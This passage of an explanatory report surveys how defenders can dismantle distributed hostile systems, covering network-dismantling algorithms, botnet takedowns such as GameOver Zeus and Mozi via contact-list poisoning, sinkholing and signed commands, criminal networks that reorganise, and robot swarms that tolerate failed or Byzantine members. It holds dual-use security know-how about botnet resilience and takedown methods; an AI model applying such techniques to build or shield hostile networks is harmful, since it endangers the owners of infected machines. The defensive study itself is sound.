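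If a defender can't reach some of the units, perhaps because they are in a country that won't cooperate, the program can exclude them from the start and look for another set. In 1,000 runs on one random network of 78,125 nodes, it found sets that differed in size by no more than 40 nodes, although two sets typically shared only 82% of their members. Assembling a target list from several sets is less effective, because how well a set works depends on the combination of nodes in it. When the team removed the nodes that appeared most often across all the runs, they had to remove 20.1% of the network instead of 17.8%.

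*NetBreaker* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of removal methods. It tests 30 methods on 185 networks of between 14 and 1.69 million nodes, and reports the share of nodes each method removed before the largest connected group fell to 10% of the original network.

| Method | Median share removed | Networks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.3% | 100% |
| Highest degree, ranked once at the start | 20.0% | 100% |
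| Highest degree, ranked again after each removal | 16.1% | 100% |
| FINDER, which learns by trial and error on other networks | 15.3% | 100% |
| Collective influence | 13.7% | 95.1% |
| Braunstein and colleagues' method | 10.9% | 96.8% |
| CoreHD | 10.7% | 100% |
| BPD | 10.7% | 98.4% |

CoreHD strips away units with fewer than two links until only the looped part of the network remains, removes the unit with the most links within that part, and repeats. BPD estimates how likely each unit is to belong to a good set to remove by passing calculations between neighbours. Both typically finished in under two seconds.

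Machine learning has not yet consistently beaten these methods. FINDER was the only learned method that completed every network. The most elaborate learned method, which uses a large language model, completed 55% of the networks and took a median of 78 minutes. Any of the serious methods is much better than random removal, and a defender gets most of that improvement just by ranking units by degree. The better methods roughly halve the remaining work, which could matter a lot if each removal needs a court order.

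The best method also depends on whether the defender expects to finish. The three methods with the lowest totals in the table leave the network largely connected until late in the process, so they ranked poorly on how much contact remained between pairs of units along the way. *Criticality and universality in network dismantling* (2026) found a similar pattern with a removal process designed to be optimal. In simulated networks of very different kinds, the large connected group and the largest looped part disappeared abruptly and at the same moment. A defender following such a plan might see little benefit for weeks and gain almost nothing if forced to stop early. Explosive Immunization removed slightly more nodes in total, a median of 11.9%, but was best at shrinking the largest group throughout the process.

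### Botnets that repair their links

All these methods work from a fixed map, but a botnet's units constantly replace contacts that have gone offline. Yen and Reiter (2012), in *Revisiting Botnet Models and Their Implications for Takedown Strategies*, studied how these replacements affect a takedown. They also questioned the assumption that links are random, since units that swap contact lists with their neighbours are unlikely to have random contacts.

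Assortativity is the correlation between the degrees of linked units. It is zero in a random network and positive when well-connected units tend to link to one another. One study estimated it for a botnet called Waledac by simulating 5,000 units that followed the botnet's rules. Each unit kept up to 500 contacts and regularly swapped part of its list with one of them. Over 50 runs, the average assortativity was 0.39, which is higher than in social networks.

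They also analyzed a day of traffic from 13 machines infected with Storm, the botnet that several teams had tried to count, and found values between 0.48 and 0.84. This is weak evidence because all 13 machines were on one local network, which may have made them more likely to contact each other. The Waledac result is stronger, though it comes from a simulation of the program rather than an observed botnet.

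Yen and Reiter built scale-free networks of 5,000 units with assortativity from 0.04 to 0.87 and removed up to 10% of the units. Targeting the highest-degree units did less damage when assortativity was moderate. The hubs formed a cluster, so removing them took out one region of the network and left fewer low-degree units stranded. Above an assortativity of about 0.6, this protection weakened because few units connected the clusters and the attack eventually hit those too.

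A better strategy was to look for units that join separate clusters. A unit's clustering coefficient is the share of possible links among its neighbours that exist. If a unit has five neighbours, ten links among them are possible, and if four exist, its coefficient is 0.4. A low value suggests that some neighbours can reach each other only through that unit. Yen and Reiter set aside units with few links and removed the rest in order of clustering coefficient, lowest first. This lengthened the paths between units more than targeting by degree did. To split the network, it worked better to remove the units whose loss would break their own neighbourhood into the most parts. None of these strategies destroyed the simulated botnets, and with 10% of the units gone, the largest group still held more than 80%.

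In simulated repair, each unit that lost a neighbour linked to a random unit within a set number of steps. After a random loss of 2% of units, some networks ended up with shorter paths than before the takedown. Assortative networks recovered better, and they kept improving as units searched further, up to ten steps. In networks with almost no assortativity, searching beyond two or three steps added little.

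The botnets recovered least well from the clustering strategy. After a 10% loss, their communication efficiency could recover to a level up to 0.2 lower than after targeting by degree, on a scale where 1 is the efficiency of the undamaged network.

A defender needs more information to use this strategy. An internet provider can estimate a machine's degree from its own traffic records, but the clustering coefficient depends on links among the machine's neighbours, which may be on other providers' networks. Yen and Reiter tested the effect of a partial view by randomly dividing the units into as many as 200 groups and choosing targets within each group from that group's own links alone. In the most assortative networks, even with 200 groups of 25 units, the largest connected part of the network ended up only about 5% bigger than when the defender saw everything. This is encouraging for 200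 network administrators who each see a small part and all act, but the test doesn't show what one of them could achieve alone.

### Criminal networks that reorganise

Police face a similar problem when they choose which members of a criminal network to remove. *Criminal network vulnerabilities and adaptations* compared five ways of choosing, in simulations with and without adaptation by the remaining members. Removing the people who lay on the most routes between others disrupted the networks fastest.

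However, being well connected doesn't make someone hard to replace. Public Safety Canada's *Organized Crime* (2016) describes a study that reconstructed a Dutch cannabis-growing network, partly from arrest records, and sorted its members by role. Some common roles had many connections but were easy to fill again. The coordinators and the owners of shops selling growing equipment held the chain together and made better targets. A defender who looks only at a map of links would miss this distinction. In a hostile software system, the equivalent might be a few machines that hold a signing key, even if they have only an average number of contacts.

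Duijn and colleagues (2014) simulated criminal networks losing members, and the simulated networks reorganised. A later paper, *Structural resilience and recovery of a criminal network after disruption*, simulated nine disruptions of a real street gang. Removing the most central and highest-ranking members did the most immediate damage, but over the long term the gang became more compact as it recovered.

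The University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025) describes a study that combined Dutch police intelligence with a model in which people weigh the benefits of working together against the risk of detection. Under pressure, networks broke into smaller, more specialised groups that were harder to detect and in some cases temporarily more active. Targeting central people worked only under specific conditions, and random or badly timed action could make matters worse. Removing hubs from a distributed autonomous system may likewise make the remaining network harder to map.

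The best strategy also depends on the size of the operation. *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks* (Duxbury and Haynie, 2020) simulated an online drug market from records of 16,847 sales among 7,295 users. Removing the market's most important members was effective on a large scale. When the attack reached only a small part of the market, deleting many weakly connected users or flooding the market with misleading signals deterred more sales. Misleading signals work by making buyers wary, so this approach may have no equivalent against machines that don't judge whom to trust, though a system of AI agents might be more like the drug market in this respect.

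Striking quickly is one way to get around reorganisation. *Topology, robustness, and structural controllability of the Brazilian Federal Police criminal intelligence network* points out that a network takes a characteristic time to settle after each attack. If police strike again before it settles, they can treat the network as fixed and use the static methods. People may take months to find new partners they trust, but a hijacked computer can contact the next address on its list within seconds, so the defender would have to remove the chosen units of a botnet almost simultaneously.

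### When the units do not need one another

Even a perfect dismantling only disconnects the remaining units, and if each unit is a complete copy of the system, they can keep operating. Removing 5% of the units to isolate the other 95% then reduces the harm by about 5%, at least until the remaining units need new orders or an update. Until then, removing the 5% that are easiest to remove would work just as well.

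Units that do need partners may still have enough of them. *NetBreaker* sets a target that lets the largest group keep 10% of the network. In a botnet of 100,000 machines, that is up to 10,000, which may be enough to flood a website. The operator can also use the pieces again by reaching one machine in each through another channel, such as fallback domain names.

Dismantling suits systems whose units must pass orders or results to one another over links they can't quickly replace. Even against these systems, defenders have often found it easier to disconnect units by filling their contact lists with false addresses than to remove them.

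## Cutting and taking over communication between networked machines

A machine in a peer-to-peer botnet can reach the rest of the botnet only through a list of addresses. A defender who changes that list can cut the machine off from its operator without physical access to the machine, although the hostile program keeps running. In 2014, defenders used this method to cut a botnet's operators off from several hundred thousand machines, after earlier attempts against the same botnet had failed.

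### How false contacts get in

In their 2013 survey of peer-to-peer botnets, Rossow and colleagues trace this weakness to two facts. Units have to cooperate to pass on orders, and they have no way to check that a new contact is a real member. Such a check would require somebody to vouch for every member, which would create a single point of failure. A unit therefore accepts almost any machine that follows the botnet's protocol, its rules for exchanging messages.

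In contact-list poisoning, a defender learns the botnet's protocol by taking apart a captured copy of its program, then runs machines that follow the protocol. These machines join the botnet as ordinary members and hand out contact lists that the defender has written. Because real members go offline all the time, the others are always looking for replacements, and they pass the false contacts on to one another.

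The survey models a botnet as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a unit, and an arrow from A to B means that A has B on its contact list. The arrows run one way because B may not list A. The number of arrows leaving a unit is the length of its contact list, and the number arriving is how many other units list it. The survey sorts units into those that accept outside connections, those behind a firewall or shared router, and those that are offline but still on other units' lists.

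Partitioning splits a botnet into groups of units that can't pass orders to each other. The defender removes every contact-list entry that links one group to another, or replaces it with an address that doesn't answer. At the extreme, this isolates every unit. In sinkholing, the defender also sets up a machine, called a sinkhole, that units connect to instead of their real contacts. The defender changes the contact lists until every active unit lists at least one sinkhole and no other machine it could reach, which gives the botnet a central server again, this time run by the defender.

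Cutting or taking over the units' communication works only if it is nearly complete. Suppose each unit has a list of 50 randomly chosen contacts, and the defender replaces 90% of all contacts at random with fake ones. The average unit still has five real contacts, and only about one unit in 200 has none. The network breaks into small pieces only when the average number of real contacts falls below one, so the defender has to replace more than 98% of them. The defender also has to do this faster than the units can find one another again.

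Rossow and colleagues generally prefer sinkholing. A sinkhole records which machines contact it and when, so internet providers can warn the owners. It also lets the defender change tactics later. Partitioning is very hard to reverse and leaves the defender as cut off from the units as the operator is. But it gives the operator nothing to attack, whereas a sinkhole stands out because so many units contact it.

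For this reason, the team tested partitioning only on single units. They isolated a unit in every botnet they tried. A unit behind a firewall could stay isolated forever if it had no backup channel. A unit that accepted outside connections soon recovered, because other units still had its address and contacted it.

### Eleven botnets in 2012

Four families of peer-to-peer botnet were active in November 2012. Sality and ZeroAccess installed other malicious programs, Zeus stole banking passwords, and Kelihos mainly sent spam. Some families had several versions, and some versions ran as several networks, so there were eleven botnets in all.

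The team used crawlers, which request units' contact lists, to count addresses in all eleven for 24 hours. In seven, they also used sensors, which wait for units to contact them. They had introduced the sensors three weeks earlier so that enough units would list them. The table adds the counts for the separate ZeroAccess networks, so it may count some addresses twice.

| Botnet | Addresses the crawler found | Addresses that answered the crawler | Addresses that contacted a sensor |
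|---|---|---|---|
| Sality, version 3 | 22,351 | 8,244 | 912,090 |
| Sality, version 4 | 2,113 | 846 | 95,809 |
| ZeroAccess, version 1 (three networks) | 47,601 | 15,537 | not measured |
| ZeroAccess, version 2 (four networks) | 1,154,329 | 278,531 | 1,403,749 |
| Zeus | 63,976 | 8,306 | 193,495 |
| Kelihos, version 3 | 15,017 | 1,877 | not measured |

The crawl and sensor counts differed most for Sality, because its units share only contacts that accept outside connections. ZeroAccess units share any contact they have, so the two counts were much closer. The sensor counts overstate the number of machines because machines change addresses. Zeus gave each machine a permanent identifier, and the sensor recorded 193,495 addresses that day but only about 140,000 identifiers. Zeus also gained up to 25,000 new machines a day, so anyone poisoning its contact lists had to keep reaching the new ones.

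The team then built prototype attacks and tested them on the live botnets. The attacks' success depended mostly on how units selected which contacts to keep.

| Botnet family | Contacts that a false entry can replace | Main obstacle | Fallback if contacts fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelihos | Older ones, all at once | Operators often changed the encryption and protocol | A domain name that leads to another infected machine |
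| ZeroAccess | Older ones | Real entries replace false ones within seconds | None found |
| Zeus | Any, up to ten per message | Automatic blacklist | Built-in addresses, then 1,000 new domain names a week |
| Sality | Those with a low reputation | Reputation scores | None, but programs it had installed might reconnect it |

Kelihos was the easiest of these botnets to take over. A defender could replace an infected machine's whole contact list at once, and the false entries spread from the few machines that accepted outside connections to the rest. The machines switched to their fallback only when no contact answered, so a sinkhole (a server run by the defender) prevented the switch by continuing to answer.

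ZeroAccess units announced themselves so often that a defender had to keep flooding the network with sinkhole announcements. But once a sinkhole's address reached a unit behind a firewall, the firewall helped the defender, because real units could not easily get through to replace that address. The prototype completely overwrote contact lists in both versions of ZeroAccess.

Zeus blocked any address that sent too many requests, which forced the team to work slowly. Its units also regularly checked that their contacts were responding properly, so the sinkhole had to follow the full protocol to stay on their lists.

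Sality was even harder to sinkhole because each unit scored its contacts, raising the score for correct answers and lowering it for wrong ones, and recommended only high-scoring contacts to others. The team's sinkholes earned good scores by behaving correctly, so units passed on their addresses. Removing the real contacts was more difficult, because a new entry could replace only a low-scoring one. The team found one flaw that let them disable high-scoring entries, but it worked only on units that accepted outside connections. They concluded that Sality was extremely resistant to sinkholing.

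### The takeover of GameOver Zeus

The peer-to-peer version of Zeus in the survey is also called GameOver Zeus. It appeared in September 2011, after researchers had routinely attacked the central servers of earlier versions. The FBI later estimated that it caused more than $100 million in losses.

The botnet had three ways of reaching its operators. Ordinary infected machines exchanged updates and contact lists with one another. The operators also chose some machines as proxies, which relayed orders outward and carried stolen data back to the operators' servers. As a fallback, the program calculated a new list of 1,000 domain names each week, with six endings such as .com and .ru. The operators needed to register only one of these names to regain contact, so a defender had to control or block all 1,000 every week.

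Two people who helped plan the 2014 operation told Krebs on Security (2014) why earlier attempts had failed. During the first attempt, the planners did not know about the proxies, and infected machines kept using them to reach the operators. The operators then studied each attack and whatever researchers published about it, and strengthened the botnet. By 2014, the planners had studied the botnet for two and a half years.

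The new operation began on Friday 30 May 2014. *GameOver* (2014), by CrowdStrike, one of the security companies involved, describes three coordinated steps. Defenders worked out the calculation that produced the fallback names and took those names away from the operators. They spread a contact list that directed machines to the sinkhole and kept the operators from introducing new contacts. They also took the operators' servers offline, so that the operators could not respond in the first few hours. According to Krebs's interviewees, the redirection covered the proxies as well as the ordinary machines.

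Each step depended on the others. If the defenders had poisoned only the contact lists, machines that went a week without an update would have turned to the domain names. If they had seized only the names, the peer-to-peer network would have kept running. If they had seized only the servers, the operators could have set up new ones and announced them through any channel that still worked.

The legal work had to be ready first. The *Second Amended Preliminary Injunction* (2014) from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania records that the court granted a restraining order on 28 May, two days before the operation began. The government had applied under seal, without telling the defendants, and relied on two federal laws that allow injunctions against fraud and the illegal interception of communications. Nautilus' *The $100 Million Bot Heist* explains that the order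 made American domain registries, which manage endings such as .com, redirect the domain names to a government-run server. The court could not command the Russian companies that managed .ru, so it ordered American internet providers to block connections to the .ru names.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* lists the operation's participants, including police from Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, and the European Cybercrime Centre. Dell SecureWorks and CrowdStrike gave technical help, and 13 other organisations, including Microsoft and Symantec, helped in other ways, such as by helping victims clean their machines. Investigators seized servers in several countries, including Canada, Ukraine and Kazakhstan.

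On 11 July, six weeks after the operation began, the government reported the results to the court. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*, all or nearly all of the active infected machines were communicating only with the substitute server, and internet providers and victims had reduced the number of infected machines by 31%. Both results came from those who ran the operation. However, Virus Bulletin (2014) reported that the Polish computer emergency team, which monitored the botnet separately, also saw a clear effect.

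Nobody knows exactly how many machines this was. The Justice Department cited estimates of between 500,000 and one million infections, while CrowdStrike counted more than two million. CrowdStrike tried to remove duplicates and called its figure a lower bound, though it acknowledged that other researchers' monitoring tools and attacks had left a lot of strange traffic on the network. The 31% fall may be more reliable than these totals because it compares counts from the same server.

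The operation also stopped CryptoLocker, a program that GameOver Zeus helped to spread. CryptoLocker encrypted victims' files and demanded a ransom, but it first had to get an encryption key from its operators' servers. Once defenders controlled the domain names it used, it could no longer encrypt files on newly infected computers. Cutting communication is enough to disable a program that needs outside contact to do harm.

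The planners had prepared for a counter-attack and were surprised when none came. But less than two months later, researchers found a new strain that shared about 90% of the old code and had no peer-to-peer network. The government had charged Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian it identified as the botnet's leader, but he remained in Russia, where it could not arrest him. In eWEEK's *Law Enforcement Crackdown Targets Gameover Botnet, Cryptolocker*, Brett Stone-Gross of Dell SecureWorks had said that nothing prevented the group from building another botnet from scratch.

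### Kelihos, ZeroAccess and Glupteba

Before 2017, each takedown of the Kelihos botnet disabled a network but did not stop anyone from building another. Researchers sinkholed the first version in September 2011 and the second in March 2012, and a third appeared with much the same weaknesses. A CrowdStrike researcher took down a version live at a security conference in 2013, according to Threatpost's *Peer-to-Peer Botnets Resilient to Takedown Attempts*. Four years later, the U.S. Department of Justice (2017) asked a court in Alaska for permission to redirect Kelihos's machines again. Police arrested the suspected operator, Peter Levashov, in the same operation.

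ZeroAccess was fairly easy to sinkhole in principle, yet in 2012 it was one of the longest-surviving botnet families. Rossow and colleagues took this as a sign that resilience alone doesn't explain how long a botnet lasts. A botnet may survive for years only because nobody has assembled the people, money and legal authority to attack it.

In December 2021, Google and several hosting companies disrupted Glupteba, a botnet that had infected about a million Windows computers and took its orders mainly from central servers. If an infected computer lost its server, the malware could search Bitcoin's public transaction record, the blockchain, for an encrypted message giving the address of a new one. Thousands of computers keep copies of the blockchain, and no court, company or domain registry can delete an entry. By mid-2022, Glupteba was spreading again.

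This kind of fallback has weaknesses because defenders can read the blockchain too. Once they have extracted the decryption key from a captured copy of the program, they can learn each new address as soon as the infected machines do, then ask a hosting company or registry to shut the server down. But defenders always act after the operators have posted an address, and the operators can post another for the price of a transaction.

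### What signed commands protect

The defenders who took over GameOver Zeus could not order every machine to delete the program, because the machines accepted only updates signed with the operators' private key. Such an order would have saved the defenders a great deal of work.

Encryption alone gives a botnet little protection. Rossow and colleagues found that almost all the botnets they studied encrypted their messages, but analysts could always recover the encryption methods and keys from the bot program. Signing commands did protect botnets. Storm didn't sign its commands, and researchers showed in 2008 that anyone could make its machines run any program they chose. By November 2012, all four active families signed their commands.

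A signature proves who wrote a command, but not when. In three of the botnets, including Zeus, commands contained nothing to show whether they were new, so a defender could record an old one and send it again. Resending helps the defender only if the operator once sent a harmless or disruptive command.

Contact lists are harder to protect with signatures than updates are. The operator can sign an update in advance because it is the same for every unit, but contacts change from minute to minute and units have to learn about them from one another. If the operator signed every list, the units would depend on a central service again. Because GameOver Zeus's contact lists were unsigned, defenders could redirect its infected machines and block the operators' orders, even though they could not forge updates or issue orders of their own.

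The private key is the other weak point, as Mozi's end showed. Mozi was a peer-to-peer botnet of home routers, video recorders and similar devices, which it infected through weak passwords and unpatched flaws, according to Microsoft's *How to proactively defend against Mozi IoT botnet* (2021). It had infected more than 1.5 million devices since 2019. The Record reported that China arrested its creators in 2021, but Mozi went on infecting thousands of devices a day for two more years.

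Activity in the Mozi botnet collapsed in India on 8 August 2023 and in China eight days later, SC Media reported. In late September, researchers at the security company ESET found the cause, a new command spreading through the botnet. According to TimesTech's *ESET Research*, the command stopped the original program, replaced it, switched off some of the infected device's services and closed off several ports, the numbered channels through which a device accepts connections. Only a small fraction of the units kept working.

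The command that shut down Mozi carried a valid signature. ESET's *Who killed Mozi?* suggests two possible senders, Mozi's creators or Chinese law enforcement, possibly with the creators' willing or forced help, but does not settle which it was. The sender did not need to map the network, poison contact lists or persuade registries in several countries, because the units checked the signature, accepted the command and passed it on. When all the units in a botnet depend on the same signing key, anyone who holds that key can use the botnet's own network to distribute an order to shut down.

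A defender can't count on this, because investigators may never find the key or the operator may have destroyed it. The strength of the key matters too. The first version of ZeroAccess used a 512-bit key, a length mathematicians first broke in 1999, while Zeus and later versions of Kelihos and Sality used 2,048-bit keys, a length nobody is publicly known to have broken.

### Infected machines, legal authority and what operators learn

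Sinkholing leaves the hostile program in place, so critics can reasonably question how much it achieves. After six weeks, 69% of the GameOver Zeus infections remained. If the number had kept falling by 31% every six weeks, it would have taken about 17 months to reach 1% of the original total, and cleaning often slows once the most attentive owners have dealt with their machines. Until the machines are clean, defenders have to keep the sinkhole running and hold every new fallback name. The Pennsylvania court issued at least four amended versions of its injunction.

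Even so, the machines stopped sending stolen passwords to criminals after the takeover. Internet providers can also use the sinkhole's records to identify the customers they need to warn, which the peer-to-peer network had made difficult. Sinkholing is therefore a form of containment, and its value depends on defenders using the time it gives them. In some later operations, courts have also allowed investigators to remove the hostile program remotely.

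Another difficulty is that the infected machines belong to strangers, who never asked for the messages a defender sends to change the machines' contact lists. Supporters reply that sinkholing adds no harm, since the machines already exchange messages with other infected machines. That argument is fair for redirecting traffic but much weaker for changing what runs on a machine. Rossow and colleagues noted that many considered remote disinfection unethical because a mistake could damage the computers it was meant to help, and they called for a debate on how far the authorities may go. Mozi's shutdown command changed settings on devices in at least two countries, and no one has shown what legal authority its sender had.

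The American court orders address part of this problem by naming the measures investigators may take and limiting the data they may collect. For GameOver Zeus, the FBI could record the addresses of machines that contacted the substitute servers, and the Justice Department stated that nobody read the contents of victims' computers or communications. For Kelihos, the government applied for a separate order to record addressing and routing data. But the machines are in many countries. An American judge can direct an American registry, but elsewhere defenders depend on foreign police and the goodwill of companies. One of the GameOver Zeus planners said that .ru was "always a challenge" and that personal ties within the domain-name business helped.

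The courts also had to act before the owners or operators knew. The judge in the Kelihos case agreed to secrecy because advance notice would have let Levashov move his operation, according to Midpage's *United States v. Levashov* (2017). That is a good reason, but secrecy means nobody argues against the operation before it begins.

Operators also learn from takedowns. Zeus became peer-to-peer after researchers had repeatedly attacked its central servers, and its operators strengthened it after each failed takedown. Researchers believe Waledac, another spam botnet, succeeded Storm, and Kelihos succeeded Waledac. Publishing the details of an attack can help the next operator, so the planners of the GameOver Zeus takedown refused to discuss the flaws they had used, and Rossow's team left details out of their survey.

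The planners replied that every added defence made the botnet more complicated, and that some of the features operators had added in response to attacks later gave the planners a way in. They also argued that criminals build botnets to steal and have limited time for research. The evidence up to 2013 partly supports them. Researchers had published several designs for much tougher botnets, but Rossow's team knew of no real botnet that used them. Kelihos kept the same basic weakness through three versions.

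This reply holds only while the operators have limited skill and time. A government could hire people to study the published designs, and Glupteba's use of the blockchain shows that criminals can adopt a strong fallback when they need one. A defender who expects the operators to learn from a failed attempt has reason to study the system longer and then act on every known channel at once, as the team that took down GameOver Zeus eventually did. But waiting also gives the network time to grow, and GameOver Zeus was adding thousands of machines a day.

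## How robot swarms cope with failed and hostile members

The defenders who took over GameOver Zeus rewrote the contact lists on its machines. Many robot swarms have no such lists, because each robot responds to its neighbors, which change as it moves. To disrupt such a swarm from the inside, a defender needs to know how it behaves when some robots break down or send false information. Roboticists have studied both cases, mostly to protect their own swarms.

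### How simple rules move a group

Bjerknes and Winfield's *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* describes ten small wheeled robots, called e-pucks, that travel as a group towards an infra-red beacon. Each robot senses only whether the beacon's light is reaching it, so it cannot tell which way the beacon lies. Robots at the front block the light from those behind.

Each robot turns away from any other that comes too close. If it hasn't done this for 2.5 seconds, it turns towards its estimate of the centre of the group. A robot in the light keeps slightly farther from its neighbours than a robot in the shade. The lit robots at the front therefore edge away from the shaded ones, which follow to stay with the group, and the swarm moves towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres a minute. A robot can't do this alone, and in the experiments it took at least five.

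Researchers long assumed that robot swarms would be robust. Swarms have many interchangeable robots and no leader, so losing a few robots should matter little. Simple robots also have few parts that can break. Papers on swarm robotics often repeated this claim, but few tested it.

### Robots that fail completely and robots that fail in part

*Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005) examines how each way a robot could fail would affect the group. To stay together, each robot regularly broadcasts its own identity and those of its neighbours by radio. If it loses contact with a neighbour, and no more than two or three of its other neighbours can still hear that robot, it assumes it is leaving the group and turns round.

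The analysis covered six faults and five group behaviours, such as moving to a beacon and surrounding it, and assumed that each fault affected less than about 5% of the robots. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect on the group, nine had minor effects and six had serious effects. A robot that lost all power did the least harm, because the others treated it as an obstacle and went round it. A robot whose motors had failed but whose radio still worked did the most harm, because the others still treated it as a member and stayed near it, so it anchored the group. A control fault that left a robot stationary could have the same effect.

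A larger swarm has more robots that might become anchors. If p₁ is the chance that a robot's motors fail, p₆ is the chance that it fails completely, and a single anchor is enough to stop the group, the chance that a swarm of N robots works is

$$R = (1-p_1)^N - p_6^N$$

The first term is the chance that no robot becomes an anchor, and the second subtracts the chance that every robot is dead. With p₁ at 0.1% and p₆ at 10%, the best swarm size is between three and four robots. At 1,000 robots, the swarm's chance of working is only about 37%. Winfield and Nembrini warned against taking this model too literally, because a swarm can sometimes pull free of an anchor. They still concluded that swarms are generally robust.

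Bjerknes and Winfield then deliberately caused failures in their ten e-pucks. They ran each case ten times and timed how long the rest of the group took to leave the failed robots behind.

| Failure | Average time to leave the failed robots behind |
|---|---|
| None (time to move the same distance) | 328 seconds |
| One robot fails completely | 387 seconds |
| Two robots fail completely | 453 seconds |
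| One robot loses only its motors | 879 seconds |
| Two robots lose only their motors | 1,279 seconds, and the swarm reached the beacon in only six of ten runs |

Destroying two of the ten robots would therefore have delayed this swarm by about two minutes, while disabling only their motors stopped it in four of ten runs. Even in the other six runs, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the failed ones.

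Bjerknes and Winfield also estimated how larger swarms would cope with failed robots. A swarm's speed falls with the square root of the number of robots, and its width grows with the square root. To get clear of a failed robot, the swarm must move half its width on average, so the time needed rises in direct proportion to the number of robots, by about 88 seconds per robot. More robots also break down during that longer time.

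The reliability estimates assume that each robot runs for an average of eight hours before failing, that every failure is of the anchoring kind, and that the swarm can recover if no more than 10% of its robots have failed. Under these assumptions, a swarm of 40 has only a 50% chance of working. A swarm of 100 would need almost two and a half hours to get clear of one failed robot, and in that time about 26 more would fail, though the swarm can tolerate only ten failures. If the robots ran for 24 hours on average, a swarm of 70 would be as reliable as a swarm of 20 whose robots run for eight. But all the measurements came from swarms of ten, so the lower reliability of larger swarms is a prediction.

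Anchoring may be of limited use to a defender. A drone with dead motors falls, so anchoring mainly affects robots on the ground or in water. A designer could also add a rule that makes robots ignore a neighbour that has stopped moving. Bjerknes and Winfield recommended something like an immune response, in which robots detect failed members and isolate them.

### Swarms that lose many robots

Some later swarms have tolerated much heavier losses when the failed robots simply stopped. *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024) describes robots that form a temporary hierarchy with one robot as its "brain". When the brain fails, another robot takes its place, so destroying it achieves little. In tests with real robots and in simulations with 65, the swarm reorganised itself after permanently losing up to two-thirds of its robots. *Fast Uniform Dispersion of a Crash-prone Swarm*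 (2019) found that robots following one simple local rule could spread through an unknown area even when they crashed often, and that performance declined gradually as crashes became more common.

These results do not show a defender the worst case, because the failed robots mostly shut down completely, which is the least harmful kind of failure, and nobody chose which robots failed to do the most damage. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) states this limit explicitly, describing its failure tests as representative rather than as a guarantee.

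Where a robot fails can matter as much as how many fail. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) tested swarms of five, ten and 20 robots in which 20–60% developed motor or sensor faults. The swarms coped unless too few working robots remained or those remaining depended on a failed one. Robots that got stuck in a narrow corridor blocked those behind them, while robots that failed outside the corridor reduced traffic and helped the rest move faster. A defender who disables robots in open ground could therefore help the swarm.

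### Members that send false information

A captured or hacked robot can choose what to tell the others, unlike one that is merely broken. Engineers call a robot Byzantine if it may send false or inconsistent information, whether because of a fault or hostile control. Even a very small minority of malicious robots can disrupt a whole swarm, according to research cited in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023).

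A classical result in computer science shows that if members of a group can only send each other ordinary messages, the honest ones are guaranteed to reach agreement only if fewer than a third of all members are hostile. In a swarm of 30 robots, the guarantee holds with at most nine hostile members.

Suppose a swarm has three robots, A, B and C, and A chooses a direction and tells the other two. B hears "left" from A, but C reports that A said "right". Either C is lying or A told them different things, and B has no way to tell which. If B always believes A, a hostile A can send B and C in different directions. If B sometimes believes C instead, a hostile C can make B disobey an honest A.

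Adding a fourth robot, D, solves the problem. B, C and D compare what A told them, and each follows the majority of the three reports it has. A single liar can no longer divide the honest robots, whether it is A or one of the others. Larger groups face a similar limit, because 30 robots can't always cope with ten hostile ones among them. If they could, three computers could each simulate ten of the robots and solve the three-robot problem, which is impossible.

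If A signs its orders digitally, C can't invent a different one, and B can prove it if A gives conflicting orders. When messages also arrive within a known time, a group that uses signatures can tolerate any hostile minority. In a swarm of 30, the defender might then have to subvert 15 robots instead of ten.

### Discarding extreme values

Many swarms need to agree on a value, such as a heading or a meeting point, and robots can do this by repeatedly averaging their own value with their neighbours'. A single hostile robot can draw all the others towards an extreme value by reporting it every time.

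*Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) studies a filter that needs only local information. Each robot assumes that at most F of its neighbours are hostile. It discards the F highest values above its own and the F lowest values below its own, or all the values on any side that has fewer than F, then averages its own value with the rest. The paper notes that engineers had already used similar rules to synchronise clocks and gather robots in one place.

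Suppose five robots can all exchange messages and must agree on a meeting point along a road. Four are honest and start at 10, 12, 14 and 20 metres. The fifth is hostile and always reports 100 metres. F is one.

| Robot's own value | Values it hears | Values it discards | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12, 14, 20, 100 | 100 | 14.0 |
| 12 | 10, 14, 20, 100 | 10, 100 | 15.3 |
| 14 | 10, 12, 20, 100 | 10, 100 | 15.3 |
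| 20 | 10, 12, 14, 100 | 10, 100 | 15.3 |

After one round, the honest robots are less than 1.5 metres apart, and further rounds bring them together at about 15.3. With plain averaging, they would all have moved to 31.2, then to about 45, and eventually to 100. The filter keeps the result between the lowest and highest honest values, though it doesn't find their true average, which is 14. A hostile robot that reports 20 instead of 100 might therefore have some influence, but it can't pull the others beyond 20.

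If the robot at 20 also turns hostile and reports 100, the filter fails because the robot at 10 discards only one of the two false values. It averages the rest and gets 34. In this group, the guarantee holds only if no more than one robot is hostile.

The filter also needs enough links, arranged in the right way. Suppose ten robots form two groups of five, one starting with the value 0 and the other with 10. Each robot hears the other four in its group and one partner in the other group. It discards the partner's value, the only one that differs from its own, so the groups never agree, even though no robot is hostile. The network is well connected by ordinary standards, since a defender would have to remove at least five robots to split it.

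LeBlanc and colleagues therefore used a stricter measure, network robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of robots, at least one group contains a robot with r or more neighbours outside its group. The ten-robot network is only 1-robust. To withstand F hostile neighbours per robot, the network of honest robots has to be (F + 1)-robust. A robot may discard F of the values it receives from outside its group, so it needs one more to use any outside information.

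The swarm's designer can't know in advance which robots will turn hostile. Removing F neighbours from each robot lowers the network's robustness by at most F, so it is enough for the whole network to be (2F + 1)-robust. A network of five robots that all hear one another is 3-robust, which meets this condition for F = 1.

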